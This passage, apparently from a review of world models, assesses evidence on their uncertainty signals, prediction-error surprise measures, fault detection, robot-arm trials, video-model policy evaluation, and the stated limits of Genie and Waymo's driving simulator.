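| World model | LucidWM's doubt | Best alternative | Entropy | Error in the predicted frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
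| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.16 |

The score of 0.10 in the last column means that the ordinary model usually predicted the next picture better in the new room than in familiar ones, so its low entropy there was partly justified. The test therefore shows that LucidWM can detect an unfamiliar place, but not that it can detect a wrong prediction.

In another test, random actions replaced the intended ones in rollouts, and doubt rose by a larger factor than any other signal. But comparing signals by factor favours those that start near zero. A signal that rises from 100 to 101 grows by a factor of only 1.01, even if its values with intended and random actions never overlap.

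A third experiment compared trust with actual errors. Wen and colleagues discarded the least trusted fifth of predicted steps at each depth, which lowered the average error by 11.0% across ten training runs. Using entropy to choose which steps to discard lowered it by 3.6%. This is better evidence that trust tracks errors, though the effect is modest.

Wen and colleagues set LucidWM's alarm threshold using only familiar frames, so they tested it on shifts it was not tuned for. The alarm went off in the new room on 25 of 29 walks, while the same formula never triggered an alarm when applied to an ordinary DreamerV3. Acting on the alarm had mixed benefits. In one maze run, the agent reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. Over 50 runs of Crafter, a survival game, choosing plans by trust cut deaths only from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps.

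In the idealised case that the theory analyses, the doubt after training equals the smallest probability in the prediction multiplied by K, the number of possible outcomes. The model's doubt about a fair die would therefore still be 1 after a million rolls, the same as for a die it had never seen rolled. This is a weakness, because high doubt can reflect real randomness as well as inexperience. In this case, doubt can also be calculated from the prediction alone, which suggests that LucidWM's advantage comes more from its training penalty than from where it reads the uncertainty.

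### When prediction error measures surprise

The simplest error signal is the distance between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the next image when it arrives. Researchers often treat a large distance as surprise at a physically impossible event. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this interpretation with V-JEPA 2 on simulated videos of a falling sphere. The sphere fell toward either a solid platform or an opening, and it either stopped at that height or kept falling.

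| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

Stopping produced the higher average error in both settings, perhaps because a sudden stop is harder to predict than continued motion. A researcher who tested only the opening would have wrongly concluded that the error detects impossible events.

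Hristov and colleagues then chose an error threshold on separate scenes and applied it unchanged. It correctly classified 80.7% of the videos with the opening but only 27.1% of those with the platform, an average of 53.9%. It also flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every sphere that stopped on the platform.

Other controls gave similarly awkward results on realistic simulated clips from the Physion++ benchmark. Repeating a single frame raised V-JEPA 2's average error, although nothing happens in a frozen video, while shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered it. The encoder received the whole clip in this test, including the frames to be predicted, so the results may not hold for ordinary forecasting.

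For models that receive actions, the prediction error contains useful information. Reversing the action raised it in LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and a related model. But in DINO-WM, one colour change raised the error by 0.050, while a wrong action raised it by only 0.003. Maes and colleagues had found that the error responded less to a colour change than to an object's sudden jump, so the ranking of disturbances depends on which ones a study compares.

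Latent error can serve as a measure of physical surprise only after engineers have tested it in the setting where they will use it. Hristov and colleagues propose six checks and treat two as decisive. The first is whether impossible events produce higher errors than possible ones under each relevant condition. The second is whether a fixed threshold keeps false alarms and misses acceptably rare in new scenes. V-JEPA 2 failed the first check with the platform, and its false-alarm rate would be too high for most uses.

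### Looking for one kind of fault

Prediction error becomes more useful when an engineer knows what kind of fault to look for. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, designed ACTUS for robots that don't move as commanded, for instance because a joint has slipped. The world model stays unchanged. For each type of fault, such as rotated or weakened commands, ACTUS calculates how the fault would change the predicted latent state. It then measures how much of the real prediction error lies in those directions:

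s = Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ r.

Here r is the prediction error, each column of J is the change that one type of fault would cause, and Σ describes the model's usual errors, so that noisy directions count less. For movements in a plane, J has only four columns, while LeWorldModel's latent state has 192 numbers. The total error adds up the errors in all 192, so the model's ordinary mistakes can hide the fault. The total can even fall when a motor weakens, because smaller movements are easier to predict.

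Li and colleagues calibrated ACTUS on normal runs and tested it on 254 altered commands. Its AUROC was up to 0.38 higher than the total error's. After an alarm, the planner compensates for the estimated fault. This raised success from 65.0% to 86.2% on PushT and from 37.8% to 43.2% on a harder cube task. On a real robot arm, ACTUS found an offset in the base joint that the joint sensors did not register, and compensating for it cut the arm's reaching error from about 36 millimetres to between 3 and 5.

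The tests on the real arm included faults that the researchers drew at random and kept sealed until the session. ACTUS therefore handled shifts it was not tuned for, but all of them had the form it assumes. It has no direction to represent a new wall or a vanished object. On the waxed table, the puck would slide as if the agent had pushed harder, so ACTUS might correctly raise an alarm but misidentify the cause as a motor fault.

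## Reports from robots, driving and released simulators

Nearly all the tests so far ran in simulators, where researchers could repeat an episode and read the true state. Real robots and released products operate in more realistic conditions, but their developers usually publish fewer trials and less detail. A developer's stated limit, such as a maximum session length, is less informative than a measured failure rate.

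### Robot arms in two new laboratories

*V-JEPA 2* reports tests of a JEPA on real robot arms. The researchers trained its predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka arm, a common research robot. They then ran the model, unchanged, on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the footage. For comparison, they tested Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions, after training it further on the same collection of recordings. The table gives the number of successes out of ten trials for each task in each laboratory.

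| Task | V-JEPA 2, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2, lab 2 | Octo, both labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| Grasp a cup | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 20 |
| Grasp a box | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Move while holding a cup | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 20 |
| Move while holding a box | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 20 |
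| Pick up and place a box | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 20 |

V-JEPA 2's lead with the cup is too large to be chance, but the individual success rates are uncertain. Thirteen successes in 20 attempts at grasping the cup are compatible with a true rate from 41% to 85%. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts at reaching are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. V-JEPA 2 also succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, although placing the box requires grasping it first. Chance might explain this, or the goal pictures or scoring may have made the grasping task harder.

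The planner looked only one step ahead. It could pick up and place an object because people supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, which the arm worked towards for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. The researchers write that without the intermediate pictures the task would need longer plans, which are harder because errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The successes are therefore evidence that the model's short predictions are accurate, but not that its long rollouts are.

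Even a one-step prediction can be quite inaccurate without causing a failure. For one reaching task, the researchers plotted the planner's score for movements in different directions. The correct movement was 10 centimetres, but the best score was for a movement of about 5 centimetres in the right direction. If the planner covered half the remaining distance each time, the hand would be within 1.3 centimetres of its goal after three moves. In three reaching tasks, the hand ended less than 4 centimetres from its goal.

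The model is also sensitive to the camera's position. It receives commands such as "move 5 centimetres along the y-axis" and has to infer from the image which way that axis points. The robot's base would show the direction, but it is often out of view. An error of 20 degrees would make a 10-centimetre movement end about 3.5 centimetres from the predicted position. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked well in all their experiments, so the success rates in the table apply to a favourable position. The outdoor drone that Rao and colleagues flew did not have this problem because its model used no images.

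In the second laboratory, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator they had trained on the same robot recordings. Cosmos succeeded in 80% of reaching trials but never picked up and placed an object. It took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and compared ten times as many candidates. Predicting in latent space was about 150 times faster per candidate. V-JEPA 2's larger search may explain part of its higher success rate, so the comparison doesn't establish that its predictions were better.

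### Testing robots inside a video model

Engineers can also use a world model to test a robot's policy, the program that chooses its movements, before running it on hardware. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, did this with Google's video generator Veo 2, which they trained further on robot recordings to predict the views of four cameras from the current views and the robot's next poses. The policy chooses its next movements from the generated views, and the model then generates the views that follow. Each episode lasts eight seconds, and people judge from the video whether the robot succeeded.

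The researchers used Veo to test eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, then ran the same tests on a real two-armed robot. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including tests in unfamiliar conditions. In familiar conditions, Veo ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

To score a ranking, the study uses the mean maximum rank violation,

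MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wᵢⱼ,

where Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if the video model ranks policies i and j the wrong way round and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, and the model predicts 50%, 55% and 20%. It has swapped the first two, which differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. The predictions are 15 to 30 points too low, but this doesn't affect the score.

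Policy rankings can stay correct despite many errors in the videos. If faulty videos turned 30% of every policy's successes into failures, true success rates of 80% and 70% would become 56% and 49%, in the same order. The ranking would be less reliable if faults affected some policies more than others, for example those that handle small objects more often. Choromanski and colleagues report that contact with small objects is still hard to simulate. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling a different one.

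To test unfamiliar conditions, the researchers edited pictures of the scene with an image generator and then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. They changed the background, added a small or large soft toy, or asked the robot to handle an object absent from the policy's training. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least and the new object the most. The MMRV was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. With so few conditions, that correlation is very uncertain, and even with five its 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.99.

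Veo's predictions also tracked differences between five policies when the background changed or a toy appeared. With new objects, all the policies did badly, which made them hard to rank. These conditions were unfamiliar to the policies but perhaps less so to Veo, which had learned from a huge collection of ordinary images and videos before training on robot data. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how a small latent world model trained only on robot recordings would handle new objects.

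The robot also behaved dangerously in some of the generated videos. When told to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it did so even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. Both behaviours recurred when the researchers recreated the scenes with props. This shows that video models can be used to find real hazards. Estimating how many hazards they miss would also require real trials of scenes in which the generated robot behaved safely.

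### Genie's stated limits

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate explorable scenes, producing each new view in response to the user's movements. When Genie 3 opened to subscribers in January 2026, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) listed several limits: sessions last at most 60 seconds, scenes don't always follow real physics, and characters can be hard to control. According to TechSpot, Google said in a talk at a game developers' conference that Genie 3 now keeps a world consistent for around a minute, up from a few seconds at first. These are the company's own descriptions, not measured failure rates.

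A consistent scene can still be wrong. Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026) describes a test in which Genie 3 generated a scene from Dorothea Lange's 1930s photograph of migrant workers. When the tester turned around inside the scene, Genie 3 had filled in a dusty landscape that suited the period. The model invented this landscape because the photograph doesn't show what was behind the camera. This doesn't matter in a game, but a robot that planned a route through an invented landscape could hit something the model had left out.

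*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version of Genie in October, with sound and Gemini models steering the simulation. It opened to eligible subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). The maximum length has doubled to roughly two minutes, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026).

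Google acknowledges that objects and visual details in Genie 4 can still drift during longer sessions, as the user moves around or after complex edits. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports this warning and collects examples that viewers noticed in Google's own demonstrations. A castle tower changes from square to round within about ten seconds, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet even though the prompt asked for a rider without one.

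The examples show that objects can change even in promotional footage, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Nobody counted the changes, and viewers who look for mistakes will report the scenes that contain them. Google, which also shortened the sequences, probably left out its worst results. Popular AI suggests a better test, in which a user repeatedly leaves an object behind a wall, walks away and returns to check whether it is still there.

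Genie 4 is also harder to evaluate as a world model because a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, helps direct events. Gemini processes the generated frames, plans what should happen next and checks whether it happened. If a simulated kitchen fire sets off the sprinklers, Gemini may have planned this from what it learned about fires in training. A sensible sequence of events would then be evidence about the combined system, not about Genie's own predictions.

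### Simulated roads

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a driving simulator built on Genie 3. The simulator generates camera images and matching lidar data, the distance measurements that Waymo's cars take with lasers. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the car's actions, and create events the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo uses the simulator to prepare and test its driving software.

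Waymo acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable in quality, and says that a more efficient version of its simulator can handle longer scenes. It shows examples but gives no error rates. Its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, but that record reflects the driving software and is weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy.

Engineers could check some of the simulator's predictions directly by starting it from a recorded drive, giving it the car's recorded actions and comparing the generated images with the real ones. But Waymo also uses the simulator to ask what would have happened if the car had not yielded to another driver. The recording doesn't show how the other driver would have reacted. They might have braked, or they might have driven on and caused a collision, and a simulation of either could look realistic.

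Rare events are hard to check for a similar reason. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data. Peddi and colleagues found that four general video generators usually continued footage of accidents with routine activity. A driving simulator with the same bias would make dangerous situations look safer than they are. Waymo's examples show that its simulator can generate dangerous scenes, such as a car going the wrong way or a driver leaving the road, but it may do so only when an engineer asks for them.

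Choromanski and colleagues cite GAIA-3, a driving world model from the British company Wayve, as another system that edits scenes to evaluate safety.

*Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy on recorded data and on short rollouts that a latent world model generates from each recorded moment. Performance first rose and then fell as the rollouts grew longer, which Li and colleagues attribute to accumulating prediction errors. But longer rollouts also increased the share of predicted data in training. A rollout of H steps adds H predicted transitions for every recorded one, so predictions make up 83% of the policy's data at 5 steps and 94% at 15. The decline could therefore come partly from too large a share of predicted data, even if the later steps were no less accurate than the first.

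### Tracing an accident to a world model

If a robot arm running V-JEPA 2 knocked over a cup, the accident could have many causes. The model might have inferred the wrong direction for the command from the camera image, or mispredicted where the hand would go. It might have predicted the movement correctly while the latent distance to the goal picture favoured the wrong action. The search might never have tried the right action, or the arm's motor controller might have carried out the command badly. Several of these could also happen together.

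Detailed logs would rule out some possible causes of a failure. Comparing the commanded movement with the joint sensor readings would show whether the controller carried out the command. The latent prediction error would be weaker evidence, because a change in lighting can also raise it.

With a driving simulator, the error could occur much longer before the accident. Suppose a simulated driver brakes when a real one would not, so the driving software passes a test it should have failed. Months later, a car running that software might crash in a similar situation. The car's logs would record its sensor data and decisions, but not the simulation error that let the software pass.

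To blame the world model for the tipped cup, investigators would also need to show that a correct prediction would have led the planner to choose a better action. In a simulator, researchers can return to the same state and try every candidate, as Tian and colleagues did with successive plans. On a real table, investigators know the outcome of only the movement the arm made, although V-JEPA 2's planner compared about 8,000 candidates for each movement in the timed tests. Setting the cup upright does not exactly restore the state in which the planner chose that movement.
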